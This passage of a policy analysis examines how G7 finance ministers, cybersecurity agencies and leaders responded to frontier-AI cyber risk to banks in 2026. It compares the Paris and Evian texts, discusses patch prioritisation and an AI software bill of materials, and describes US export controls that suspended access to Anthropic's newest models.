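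The CEG did not say whether the imaginary attackers used AI, and none of the five senior officials quoted in the various national versions of the release mentioned AI. One of them was Champagne, the Canadian finance minister, who in April had compared Mythos with the Strait of Hormuz. In the version from the Bank of Canada (2026), he spoke only of cyber threats that "continue to evolve". If AI had been an important part of the scenario, somebody would probably have said so by the end of July, when mentioning it would have made the exercise sound more timely. This is weak evidence, though, because the organisers may have had reasons to keep the scenario private.

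Much of what the authorities practised would be useful whether or not the attacker had an AI model. A central bank needs current telephone numbers in either case. But AI could change the pace and number of attacks. Officials who have rehearsed one large incident over a few days may not be ready for new attackers every night, each with an exploit built from the latest patch.

Ivan Odonnat, a director general at the Banque de France, said the exercise showed that G7 authorities can share critical information quickly and act together, according to the bank's *Le groupe d'experts cybersécurité du G7 conduit avec succès son exercice* (2026). He may be right, but none of the authorities published how long anything took, what went wrong, or which improvements from earlier exercises had worked.

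The exercise came too early to result from the Paris pledge, and its design drew on lessons from 2024 and later workshops. There is no sign that the organisers added a capable AI model to the scenario at a late stage, though they could have.

By the end of July the CEG had also adopted a long-term exercise strategy, meant to make such simulations more frequent and more consistent. The last two were about two years apart. The release does not specify how often the exercises will take place, or whether the group adopted the strategy before or after Evian. Even so, a standing programme is useful because the authorities can add a new scenario without starting from scratch. This could help with the exercises on AI-driven attacks that the finance chiefs announced in October.

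### What the cybersecurity agencies said about AI and patching

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group wrote in its declaration of 27 May that attackers were using large language models as weapons and that AI systems had themselves become valuable targets.

The group wrote that software security is more important because of new AI capabilities "such as AI-assisted vulnerability discovery and AI-assisted code generation", which comes close to describing Mythos without naming it. For the same reason, the group advised organisations to prioritise "smart, efficient patching to target the most critical vulnerabilities".

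An organisation should therefore install the most urgent patches first, rather than in the order they arrive. Suppose a bank receives 300 patches in a month and has the staff to test 40 properly. It should start with patches for programs that outsiders can reach over the internet, flaws that already have an exploit, and systems whose failure would stop payments. The file-transfer program in the Bank A example meets all three conditions. A patch for the software that books meeting rooms can probably wait.

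The advice is sound, but it was standard practice well before Mythos. The agencies more or less acknowledged this when they wrote that greater automation by attackers would require "fundamental cybersecurity principles" and broad modernisation. Capable models also make it harder to rank patches by urgency, because the lack of a known exploit is now a much weaker reason to postpone one.

The agencies' declaration covers patching, which the finance ministers' communiqué left out, although there is no evidence that the ministers asked for this. The declaration addresses every sector and contains nothing specific to banks, such as how to patch a payment system that must keep running during the day.

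The agencies also argued in the declaration that technology vendors should make their products secure by design, so that the burden of security does not fall on small and medium-sized firms. This could help the financial sector indirectly by making banks' smaller suppliers more secure.

The declaration sets no tasks with individual deadlines. The group planned a second meeting in the autumn to review progress and finish its work before the United States took over the presidency. After the May meeting, the European Commission said it would continue working with partners on AI and cybersecurity.

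### A list of ingredients for AI systems

In mid-May, a few days before the finance ministers met, the agencies published their one finished product on AI, a list of minimum elements for an AI software bill of materials. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is an inventory of the components in a program. Most software contains a great deal of code that its seller did not write, so when somebody finds a flaw in a widely used component, a company can check the inventories to see which of its programs contain it.

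An AI system needs a longer list, because its behaviour also depends on its model and training data. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) proposed fifty elements in seven groups, which cover the inventory itself, the system as a whole, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance.

For example, suppose a bank buys an AI tool that reads incoming payment requests and flags possible fraud. The inventory would include:

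- the name, version and producer of the model, and any earlier model from which the supplier developed it;
- a hash of the model file, which is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file;
- where the training data came from, how the supplier collected and labelled it, and whether it includes sensitive financial records;
- the outside software libraries that the tool needs in order to run;
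- a link to a database of known vulnerabilities in the tool.

If researchers later discovered that someone had tampered with the earlier model, the bank could search its inventories and find the fraud tool within minutes. Without the inventories, it would have to write to each of its suppliers and wait for replies. The bank could also compare the hash of its own copy with the one in the inventory to check that nobody had replaced the file.

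The agencies said the elements on the list are not mandatory and create no standards or legislation, although some countries may require similar information under their own laws. An inventory also does little unless it feeds into tools that scan for and manage vulnerabilities. The group considered adding an element for an AI system's autonomy, which would help a company judge how much damage a compromised system could do. It decided against this, partly because countries may deal with the question differently. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that the document will probably change as the technology does.

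A more basic limitation is that the list helps organisations protect the AI systems they use, whereas the finance ministers worried that an attacker could use an AI like Mythos to find flaws in ordinary software. The file-transfer program in the Bank A example contains no AI. An ordinary SBOM would help there, and the agencies noted that the AI version supplements the ordinary kind rather than replacing it. They also drafted the list between August 2025 and February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

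The group's other new publication was Canadian-led guidance on post-quantum encryption, according to ANSSI's *G7* (2026), the French agency's summary of the May meeting. Neither of the group's new publications was about defending against AI that finds vulnerabilities.

### The digital ministers' declaration

The G7's digital and technology ministers met in Paris on 29 May, two days after the agencies. They made secure AI the first of their four priorities. In their declaration (G7, 2026), they recognised that malicious actors may misuse AI for cyberattacks and to develop chemical, biological and radiological weapons capabilities. They also wrote that governments need to understand advanced AI, and acknowledged that the Cybersecurity Working Group's work had informed their discussions. They offered no advice on patching and did not discuss banks.

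The ministers' one new plan on AI security was to start discussing how to make methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare. The discussions would involve the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that does economic research, and members of an international network of bodies that test advanced AI. The ministers also praised a revised framework under which AI developers voluntarily report how they manage risks. The framework is part of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan began during its 2023 G7 presidency.

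Comparable assessments could eventually help financial regulators. If the British and Japanese governments reached different conclusions about the same model's hacking skills, a common method would make it easier to see why. But the ministers promised only to begin talking, and gave no date for a result.

The Digital G7 spent its political effort, at least in public, on issues other than AI security. Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* reports agreement on principles for protecting children online and differences with the United States over AI's energy use.

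### Did the CEG answer the Paris request before Evian?

There is no sign of a public answer. The exercise release of 31 July lists the CEG's recent publications, including the 2025 statement on AI, the 2025 reconnection framework and the January roadmap on quantum computers, but nothing from May or June.

The list is incomplete, since it also omits the December 2025 principles, but it would have been odd to leave out a paper on frontier AI written at the ministers' request a few weeks earlier. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Reconnection Framework Best Practice Technical Annex* (2026), which expands on the 2025 framework, came out on 31 July, six weeks after the summit.

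The CEG was unlikely to produce a substantial public document in a month. Its roadmap on quantum computers appeared sixteen months after its first statement on the subject. The cybersecurity agencies spent about seven months drafting their list for AI systems and published it three months later. Even the press release about the May exercise, barely two pages long, took more than ten weeks. Every member must agree to such texts, and several authorities in each country may want changes.

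The CEG may also have worked in private during the month of intensive work that Katayama had described. Its experts could have exchanged confidential papers or briefed the officials drafting the leaders' statement. The group marked its 2025 statement on AI "TLP:CLEAR", which lets anyone share it, but the same labelling system has stricter levels for material that must stay with its recipients. A candid assessment of where banks are most exposed to AI-driven attacks would belong at one of those stricter levels.

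## What did the leaders adopt on AI and cyber risk at Evian?

The leaders adopted a single paragraph on AI and cyber risk. They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to continue discussing AI, asked the CEG to share information and identify best practices "as appropriate", and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to other institutions. They did not ask anyone to report back, and they set no deadline, although they did set dates on drug trafficking and critical minerals.

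### Where the paragraph sits

Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, listed nine statements that the G7 leaders had adopted unanimously at Evian. *Six takeaways from the G7 summit in Évian* (Bertuzzi, Liboreiro and Vakulina, 2026) reported that European officials had been pessimistic beforehand about agreeing joint texts on the most contentious issues.

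The growth statement is mostly about trade imbalances, energy and supply chains. It covers AI in one paragraph at the end of its section on the global economy. Kirton (2026), in *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance*, counted 9,161 words in the nine documents. The AI paragraph has about 150, nearly a third of them about quantum technology.

The G7 leaders issued nine separate texts at Evian, which let partner countries choose which ones to support, according to Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026). Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the growth statement. Brazil and India did not, though both supported the texts on cancer and on children's safety online. The Paris texts had given Kenya and South Korea no part in the work on AI and cyber risk. At Evian, the two countries endorsed the paragraph on that work, but the G7 leaders gave them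 no task in it.

### What the leaders asked for

The G7 leaders began by asking their finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the emerging opportunities and potential risks of AI, "including in the financial sector". They cited the rapid progress of frontier models. The ministers and governors were to coordinate with financial supervisors and representatives of "global financial institutions and tech companies", and to consider the effects on productivity and jobs.

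The leaders did not mention cyber risk in this first sentence, so a finance minister could meet their request by discussing only office jobs with a bank's chief executive and someone from a software company.

The list of people to involve is probably the most useful part. "Global financial institutions" seems to mean large private banks, since the leaders used "international financial institutions" for the IMF and the development banks one paragraph earlier. Technology companies supply both the flawed software and the models that find the flaws, so officials who discuss the problem without them or the banks will miss a lot.

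Press coverage made the request sound firmer than it was. A Reuters report carried by techpartner.news said the leaders had tasked officials with "assessing" how frontier models could affect financial stability. An assessment has to produce a finding, which a discussion does not. The leaders also wrote "ask" in this text, though they wrote "task" in several others. They may have done so only because G7 central banks are largely independent of their governments, and a president or prime minister cannot give them orders.

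The second request went to the CEG. In wording close to that of the Paris communiqué, the leaders asked it to "enhance information sharing and identify best practices" in light of recent developments in frontier models. This is the only sentence that gives an AI task to a group that works solely on cyber risk in finance. The phrase "as appropriate" comes before both verbs, so the CEG can decide how much of either to do. The leaders did not specify what information they meant or who should receive it. The request would cover a private warning from the US Treasury to the other members about which kinds of banking software a new model was good at breaking, but it would also cover a public list of links to old guidance.

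The leaders then encouraged "further dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and relevant institutions in existing G7 groups". The agencies are presumably those in the Cybersecurity Working Group, and the relevant institutions must include the financial authorities in the CEG. Such dialogue would address a real gap, since each side would need what the other knew in a case like Bank A's. But "encourage" is the weakest verb in the leaders' paragraph, and they made nobody responsible for starting the dialogue. "Existing" suggests that they did not want a new group.

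In the last sentence, the leaders say they intend to continue supporting the financial system's preparedness for the risks and opportunities of quantum technology, consistent with a report by a G7 central bank working group, and that they "remain committed" to securing quantum supply chains. Governments were already doing both. The leaders did not mention the CEG's January roadmap for new encryption, which includes suggested target dates.

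### The paragraph against the yardstick

The table uses the same five questions as for the Paris promises. The last row is for comparison and comes from the G7's *Leaders’ declaration on the fight against drug trafficking* (2026).

| Request or promise | Who acts | What they do | By when | With what means | How they report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion of AI | Finance ministers and central bank governors | "Further discuss" opportunities and risks | No date | Coordination with supervisors, financial institutions and tech companies | Not stated |
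| Information sharing and best practices | CEG | Improve sharing and identify practices, "as appropriate" | No date | Not stated | Not stated |
| Dialogue | Cybersecurity agencies and "relevant institutions" | Talk more | No date | Existing G7 groups | Not stated |
| Quantum preparedness | G7 governments | Continue existing efforts | No date | A central bank working group's report | Not stated |
| Ports network against drug trafficking | "Relevant Ministers" | Connect the main ports of G7 members and partners | November 2026 | An inventory of best practices, possible joint visits | Not stated |

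None of the requests on AI is a concrete measure in the sense used here. The ports network comes much closer. Its main activities are also coordination, information sharing and best practices, but the leaders created it, told ministers to have it running by November, and described how it might work. They could have asked for a similar network of duty officers at central banks and cybersecurity agencies without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

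The leaders did not name Mythos or any other model, mention patching, or commit money to their requests. They mentioned AI companies only as parties to talk to, and did not require them to warn banks about flaws or let governments test a model before release. The leaders made firmer demands of technology companies in their text on children's safety, which the G7 published the same day. They wrote that digital service providers "must implement effective detection and removal measures" against child sexual abuse material.

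The G7 (2026) declaration on critical minerals is even more specific. The leaders aimed to cut their dependence on any single outside supplier of rare earths and permanent magnets to below 60% by 2030, and told ministers to set a target for other minerals before the end of the year. They also set up a platform that will, among other things, "conduct emergency exercises". G7 financial authorities had just completed a cyber exercise, but the leaders did not ask them to hold one on AI.

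Minerals had been on the G7's agenda since at least the previous year, and Mythos was only ten weeks old. But the leaders could agree on specifics at short notice when they wanted to, as they did on the Ebola outbreak, which was newer still. According to Kirton, the World Health Organization declared the outbreak an emergency of international concern on 17 May, the day before the finance ministers met in Paris. A month later, the G7's *Leaders' call for a coordinated response to the Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* (2026) included an American commitment to spend up to $500 million more on the response. The comparison is a little unfair, because the leaders were largely recording sums that individual members had offered, governments have fought Ebola before, and it is much less obvious what the G7 should have bought to protect banks from Mythos.

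Like the AI paragraph, most of what the leaders agreed at Evian had no deadline. In the full version of the assessment, dated 29 July, Kirton (2026) found a precise deadline in only 8 of the summit's 172 commitments.

### AI in the other eight documents

AI appears in two of the other documents, but neither deals with attacks on banks. In the G7's *Leaders' call on the fight against cancer* (2026), the leaders promoted AI for combining medical data, detecting tumours early and helping doctors make decisions. In the text on children's safety, they wanted chatbots to have protective default settings and parental controls, and they supported industry efforts to help young people tell real images from synthetic ones.

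The G7 (2026) leaders mentioned one cyber threat to finance in their geopolitical statement, where they repeated the need to work together to address North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts and cybercrimes. That statement does not mention AI. The G7's *Leaders' Declaration on Tackling Migrant Smuggling* (2026) covers cooperation with online platforms to remove smugglers' content, and the *Leaders' declaration on mutually beneficial international partnerships* (2026) mentions resilient digital infrastructure in passing. The texts on drugs, minerals and Ebola contain nothing on AI.

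Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, gives the impression that the leaders adopted more, writing that they had unanimously agreed to the "sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. Because the article also discusses cyberterrorism and frontier models, this reads like a promise to test systems such as Mythos jointly, which would have been the summit's most important AI commitment.

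The words come from the text on children's safety, and Bitter left off the end of the sentence, which gives the purpose of the data, evaluations and standards as "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". In that sentence, the leaders only observed that science and policymaking benefit from such things. Shortly afterwards, they undertook to work with others to support this research. A shared method for testing whether a chatbot harms teenagers would not measure whether a model can break into a payment server. In May, the G7 digital ministers planned to start discussing how to make AI risk assessments comparable, which was closer to what Bitter describes, but the leaders did not repeat that plan.

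At his closing press conference, Macron also described a plan that is in none of the nine documents. He said several democracies would build a platform for cooperation on frontier AI over the coming months, to set common standards and share what they learned about the models' effects on cybersecurity. Ministers would meet in September to finalise the work. "This is exactly what we have agreed upon", he told reporters. The plan is more ambitious than the written paragraph and has a date. It also has the same weakness as Katayama's account of the Paris meeting, because it rests on what one participant, the summit's host, said afterwards.

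### How the G7 Research Group judged the result

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, to which both Kirton and Bitter belong, counts and grades what leaders agree at each summit. Its first count, published the day after Evian, was 182 commitments, including 21 in the growth statement. By the end of July Kirton had revised these figures to 172 and 16, and cut the number of "ambitious" commitments in the growth statement from 11 to 7, although the wording of the documents had not changed. Deciding what counts as a commitment evidently takes a lot of judgement, so small differences in the counts between summits don't mean much.

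In July, Kirton concluded that the leaders made "no commitments on AI" apart from the ten on children's safety. Kirton defines a commitment as public, collective, precise, forward-looking and politically binding, and a request to "further discuss" AI is not very precise. Elsewhere in the same assessment, however, Kirton writes that there were "few" commitments on AI and quantum computing, and assigns all 16 commitments in the growth statement to the economy. Some of those 16 may therefore concern AI.

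*2026 Evian Summit Goals Set and Met* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), a report edited by two other members of the group, was more favourable. It compares the leaders' texts with goals the group had written before the summit. The goal of stronger international cooperation on assessing and reducing AI risks received a B. The grader cited the request to finance ministers and the sentence on dialogue between agencies, but not the request to the CEG, which is the most specific of the three.

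The grading scale starts at 45% for an F, so a B, at 75%, is nearer the middle than it looks. The graders also looked for matching language, whether or not it required anyone to act. They gave the quantum sentence an A− for the goal of safely adopting new encryption, though it does not mention encryption. They counted the request to finance ministers a second time, toward a goal on retraining workers, and gave it a C−. A goal on countering foreign interference, including cyberattacks, got an F because the graders found nothing to match it.

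Bitter argued that Evian's substance made up for its small number of digital commitments. The number had fallen from a record 70 commitments on AI, quantum and other digital technology at the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, about two-thirds of them on AI, by Scott's count in *G7 France*. Bitter based the claim about substance on the leaders' session with AI executives, the reported "trusted partners" scheme, the requests on cyber risk and the misread line about evaluations. Of these, only the requests both appear in the adopted texts and concern cyber risk.

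### Does a request like this commit anybody?

Two days after the summit, Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, criticised the leaders for merely asking ministers and governors to "discuss" AI further, without addressing the urgent need for stronger public guardrails on its development. It attributed this to France's agenda, which, to keep Donald Trump involved, left out subjects on which the United States would not engage or would take a position the others could not accept. Those subjects included financial stability and the broad governance of digital technology, and AI attacks on banks involve both. Kirton offers a similar explanation, that the United States was still working out its own position on common AI rules after Mythos.

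Chatham House's criticism is right about the first request, which is almost impossible to fail. It is less complete on the rest because it does not mention the CEG. Asking the CEG to identify best practices at least implies that some should eventually exist, and people can later ask to see them.

Officials take such requests seriously. A government that ignores a leaders' statement may have to explain itself to the others, which is roughly what Kirton means by "politically binding". *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) put members' average compliance with past AI and related digital commitments at 74%, and at 91% for those made in Kananaskis. An earlier check, in the G7 Research Group's *G7 France*, had found 83% by December 2025.

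Those percentages are a poor guide to the Evian paragraph. The 2025 check covered six of 70 commitments, and the long-run average is based on 22. The figures also apply to texts that the group had accepted as commitments, and Kirton mostly denies that the AI paragraph is one. Vague requests are also easy to comply with. The finance ministers could comply fully by holding one more discussion of AI, which would not make Bank A any safer.

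A leaders' request can still give an expert group authority and priority. A CEG member who wants two more analysts, or an hour of a central bank governor's time, can now cite a sentence that every G7 leader, including Trump, approved. But the CEG already had instructions from the finance ministers and had begun work in May. It lacked a deadline and someone expecting a result, and the leaders provided neither.

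Dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and financial authorities was the one request where the leaders' authority could have made an obvious difference, but they chose only to "encourage" it. A finance minister usually can't tell the national cybersecurity agency what to do, because the agency answers to a different part of the government. A president or prime minister is much better placed to get the two sides to talk.

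## How did the finance ministers' work shape the leaders' text?

The finance ministers and governors supplied most of the wording of the leaders' paragraph on AI. The leaders' request to the CEG is almost identical to a sentence in the ministers' Paris text, and their request for more discussion of AI reworks another. Between May and June, the negotiators dropped the CEG's mapping of AI-related cyber risks and added a sentence about cybersecurity agencies. Nobody seems to have published an account of those negotiations, so most of the evidence comes from comparing the documents.

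### The two texts side by side

The table compares the communiqué G7 ministers and governors issued on 19 May with the growth statement G7 leaders adopted on 17 June.

| Subject | Paris, 19 May | Evian, 17 June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEG's work on AI | "enhance information sharing and identify best practices", "where appropriate" | The same two tasks in the same words, "as appropriate" | Almost none |
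| Who discusses AI | "experts" from central banks, ministries, supervisors and financial institutions | Ministers and governors, with supervisors and financial institutions | Higher rank |
| Technology companies | Absent | "tech companies" join the discussion | New |
| Scope of the discussion | AI "in the financial sector" | AI, "including in the financial sector" | Wider |
| Productivity and jobs | Central banks and ministries monitor the effects; dashboard due in November | Ministers and governors consider "implications for productivity and labour markets" | Kept, without the dashboard |
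| Quantum technology | Further work by two expert groups; a new report | Continued efforts "consistent with" that report; secure supply chains | Kept, with supply chains added |
| Mapping of AI cyber risks | CEG "undertaking additional efforts to map" them | Absent | Dropped |
| Cyber incidents and threat assessments | CEG "will address" the first and "undertake" the second | Absent | Dropped |
| Cross-border exercise | "completion" noted | Absent | Dropped |
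| Cybersecurity agencies | Absent | "further dialogue" with "relevant institutions" | New |

The passage on the CEG changed least. The two versions share fifteen consecutive words, and the match ends only because the leaders wrote "artificial intelligence" where the ministers had written "AI". But in May the ministers described work the CEG was already doing, whereas in June the leaders asked the CEG to do it. Someone who read only the leaders' statement might think the work had not begun.

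Katayama had picked out the same two tasks, and left out mapping, in her summary of 19 May published by Japan's FSA. The delegations may therefore have regarded those two tasks as the core of their agreement a month before the leaders repeated it.

In their first request, the leaders asked ministers and governors to "further discuss" AI because their experts were already discussing it, and the ministers had welcomed those talks in the Paris text in May. The request formally moved the discussion up to people who can assign staff, spend money and, in some countries, give instructions to supervisors. But the ministers had already talked about Mythos in Washington and again in Paris, so the leaders were partly asking them to continue.

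The leaders also tied their discussion of AI more closely to models like Mythos. The finance ministers' communiqué mentions frontier models only in its paragraph on cybersecurity, and its separate paragraph on AI contains nothing specific to the past year. The leaders' text combines the two subjects, begins with the "rapid advancement of capabilities" of frontier models, and extends the discussion beyond finance.

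### What the negotiators left out

Mapping is the biggest loss, because it was the only one of the CEG's three AI tasks that the ministers had not qualified with "where appropriate". It also has the most obvious product, since anyone can ask to see a map, or at least ask whether one exists. Sharing information helps much less if nobody has collected it. Officials who had mapped the risks might have known, before an attacker did, that the forty banks in the earlier example all ran the same file-transfer program.

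The leaders did not cancel the mapping, however. A summit statement does not repeal a ministers' communiqué, so the CEG could continue working under its instructions from Paris. The negotiators may have wanted a short paragraph and seen no need to request work already under way. That would also explain why they left out the exercise, which was over. Some government may not have wanted the leaders to be seen waiting for a result, but neither text contains evidence of this.

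The leaders' growth statement also left out much of the finance track's other business, so AI fared fairly well by comparison. In its press kit for the Paris meeting, the French Treasury named three financial stability priorities for the finance track: managing cyber crises, responding to the risks of frontier AI, and extreme weather. Only frontier AI made it into the growth statement. The leaders also omitted the ministers' paragraphs on cross-border payments and on lenders outside the banking system.

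### How ministers' wording reaches a summit

The French Treasury's *France's G7 Presidency in 2026* describes how "deputies", senior officials from finance ministries and central banks, do much of the finance track's technical work. They meet several times between the ministers' meetings. The French Treasury and the Banque de France prepare these meetings while France holds the presidency.

The leaders' documents pass through other hands. Each leader has a personal representative called a sherpa, after the guides who help climbers up Himalayan peaks. The sherpas negotiate the summit texts on every subject, from Ebola to rare earths, and depend on ministries for the technical passages. A paragraph on finance usually travels something like this:

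1. An expert group such as the CEG tells the deputies what it is working on and what it could realistically take on next.
2. The deputies negotiate the communiqué line by line, and the ministers and governors settle whatever is still in dispute.
3. The country holding the presidency puts the finance passages into a draft summit statement. The sherpas show the draft to the ministries concerned at home.
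4. The sherpas bargain over the wording, sometimes trading a concession on one subject for a gain on another. The leaders resolve the last disagreements or drop the sentences that cause them.

Wording that ministers have already agreed on is very useful at the third step. The US Treasury had accepted the sentence about the CEG in May, so the American sherpa could accept it in June without reopening the question. Any new phrase needed the agreement of every delegation, in a month when the United States and its allies were arguing about many other issues. This may be why the new sentence on cybersecurity agencies is so mild.

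The ministers met first, and the French Treasury described their Paris meeting as preparation for the summit, which suggests that the leaders' wording came from the ministers' text. But officials often work on several documents at once, so a draft of the summit statement could already have existed in May, and the ministers may have borrowed from it.

At least part of the leaders' text was circulating before they adopted it. News On Japan's *All of Prime Minister Takaichi's Proposals Included in G7 Statement* described a draft with a passage on helping countries build up 90 days of oil reserves. The article covers energy and minerals, so it doesn't show when the AI paragraph was written.

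### The contrast with global imbalances

The same growth statement has a section on global imbalances, the persistent gaps between countries with large external surpluses, such as China, and countries with large deficits, such as the United States. The finance track gave the leaders far more material for this section.

The ministers and governors had started a year before. In the second of their two Paris statements, which followed talks with partner countries, the G7 finance chiefs recalled that they had "initiated work" on the causes and risks of imbalances in May 2025, in the Canadian town of Banff. France then added several layers of preparation, which the French Treasury sets out in the press kit:

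- Four academic economists, among them Gita Gopinath of Harvard and Chong-En Bai of Tsinghua University in Beijing, spent several months on a report and delivered it to Macron on 30 March 2026.
- A G7 working group, chaired by the chief economists of the French Treasury and the Banque de France, examined the technical questions. Its material included scenarios for what would happen if governments did nothing.
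- French officials held regular discussions with a study group that the United States had set up on the same subject as chair of the G20.

By May the finance chiefs had agreed on the problem and listed remedies. They wrote that deficit countries should save more and reduce government borrowing, and that surplus countries should strengthen demand at home, for example with better social safety nets.

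The leaders adopted most of this. Their sentence on deficit countries is identical to the ministers', as is their remark that "coordinated action would be welcome". They credited their finance ministers and central bank governors with starting the work after the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, although the ministers said it had begun a month before the summit. They also called on the IMF and the OECD to monitor and report on how policies in the major economies contribute to the imbalances.

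In their AI paragraph, the leaders cited no finished work on AI, and the only completed work they cited was the central banks' report on quantum technology. They referred AI back to the finance ministers, who had raised it with them.

| | Global imbalances | AI and cyber risk in finance |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the G7 finance chiefs' work | May 2025 | Spring 2026 for frontier models, building on earlier CEG papers |
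| Preparation before Evian | Academic report, working group, scenarios | Mapping under way, nothing published |
| What the leaders adopted | A diagnosis and a list of remedies | Requests for discussion, sharing and dialogue |
| Who reports back | IMF and OECD | Nobody named |

The comparison explains much of the AI paragraph's weakness. Leaders meet for three days and rely on officials for specialised proposals, and the officials had few AI proposals ready that every government had approved.

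Even after a year's preparation, though, the leaders only "aim for specific policies" in the imbalances section and do not name the policies that any particular country will adopt. Better preparation on AI would probably have given the leaders more to put in their text, but it would not have obliged them to commit to much.

The section is also evidence that the negotiators read the ministers' drafts closely. They put the advice to surplus countries before the advice to deficit countries, moved higher investment from first to last in the list of remedies, and replaced "sustainable" with "durable" in the heading. Since they edited in such detail, they presumably left the CEG sentence almost unchanged because nobody objected to it.

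### What the shared wording can prove

Fifteen identical words in the two passages, including a slightly clumsy reference to "the recent developments regarding frontier" models, cannot be a coincidence. Either the negotiators copied the communiqué, the same officials wrote both passages, or both passages come from an earlier draft. The promise to share information and best practices would not prove much alone, because it is common in G7 documents, and the leaders also made it about smuggling through ports.

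In each of these cases the finance track contributed to the paragraph, but it is much less clear which government wanted it there. France chaired both meetings. Its finance minister and central bank governor led the finance track together, and the Banque de France listed a study of AI's impact on cybersecurity and a cyber crisis exercise among the presidency's plans. French officials could have moved the sentence from one document to the other as a matter of routine, without any minister pressing for it.

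The leaders may also have wanted to address AI regardless of what happened in Paris. On 16 June, Kirton wrote that none of the G7 leaders was an expert on AI and that Mythos had shocked them all by exposing weaknesses in the systems that protect their armed forces, governments and companies. Kirton gives no source for what the leaders thought, but the claim is plausible. If it is right, Mythos put AI on the summit's agenda and the finance ministers mainly supplied acceptable wording.

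The sentence on cybersecurity agencies probably came from another source, because neither of the Paris statements contains anything like it. The G7 digital ministers' declaration of 29 May acknowledged the agencies' work, but in different words and without suggesting that the agencies talk to financial authorities. A reasonable guess is that the sentence came from the sherpas, who deal with every track at once and so were well placed to notice that the CEG and the Cybersecurity Working Group were working separately on related problems.

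The leaders may have added technology companies to the list simply because they had invited the heads of a dozen of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to lunch on the day they adopted the statement. Calling for only bankers and officials to discuss AI would have been a little awkward with those guests present.

### Japan at Evian

The public record of what Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi did at Evian only slightly supports the idea that Japan pushed for the subject to be taken up there after Paris. Japan is still the obvious candidate, since Katayama had wanted decisions by the summit.

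Takaichi did raise the issue. According to the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026), she told the leaders and executives at the lunch on 17 June that it was important to address the "serious risks posed by frontier AI". She added that cybersecurity mattered in critical infrastructure such as finance, telecommunications and electricity. This is close to Katayama's concern, though finance was one of Takaichi's three examples. The ministry's summary gives at least as much space to investment in "trustworthy AI" and to her hope of hosting an AI summit in Japan.

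That morning the leaders had held a two-hour session on economic growth, the theme of the statement that contains the AI paragraph. The Japanese foreign ministry's *Working Session on “Reviving a Balanced, Shared and Sustainable Economic Growth”* (2026) records Takaichi's remarks on trade imbalances, excess industrial capacity and the value of IMF and OECD analysis, but none on AI or cyber risk.

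Takaichi did not include AI in finance when she listed Japan's successes after the summit. In her opening statement to the press, published in Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Press Conference by Prime Minister TAKAICHI Sanae*, she described three proposals on energy security and a plan for joint stockpiles of critical minerals, and said the minerals plan had gone into the summit's documents. She mentioned AI only in connection with a technology partnership between Japan and Britain. Jiji Press' *Takaichi Sees Progress on Economic Security, China at G7 Debut* (2026) reported that the leaders' statements reflected her proposals on economic security and China, but the article did not mention AI.

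Takaichi's energy proposals are clearly reflected in the growth statement. The leaders encouraged oil-importing countries to build 90 days of reserves, and they named POWERR Asia, a Japanese initiative to strengthen energy supplies in the region. Takaichi had been promoting both, and neither was in the finance ministers' May passage on energy. The AI paragraph shows no similar sign of Japanese influence. It omits Katayama's two distinctive requests in Paris, which were for prompt patching and for like-minded countries to have access to frontier models.

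Japan could still have argued for the paragraph in private, through its sherpa or finance deputies. Takaichi also had good reasons to talk about oil at a press conference during an energy crisis. But the Japanese government was quick to claim credit for what it had won at Evian, and it did not publicly claim credit for the paragraph.

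## Why did the summit's AI talks turn to access to American models?

On 12 June, three days before the summit opened, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Other governments at Evian were therefore more concerned with whether they could use the models at all than with best practices. Diplomats discussed a "trusted partners" scheme with the US commerce secretary, but the leaders did not adopt one, and the Evian growth statement does not mention access. The United States lifted the controls on 30 June. No G7 government appears to have announced a trusted partners scheme by December.

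### The order of 12 June

At the start of June, access to Mythos was expanding outside the United States. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic said it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the roughly 50 that already had Mythos Preview. The first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The new group covered power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and many of its members maintained software that other organisations depend on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

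TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists 14 of the countries, which an unnamed person had identified to the Financial Times. The list includes every G7 country outside the United States except Britain, but it was evidently incomplete.

On the day of that announcement, Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It asks developers to voluntarily give the US government access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before anyone else, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). The order also provides for a "clearinghouse" to coordinate the search for software flaws and distribute patches.

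Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Three days after the release, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to the company. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

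*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office to Lutnick, notes that the department had acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The United States had long used such controls on the chips that run AI. This was probably the first time it had applied them to particular models, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*.

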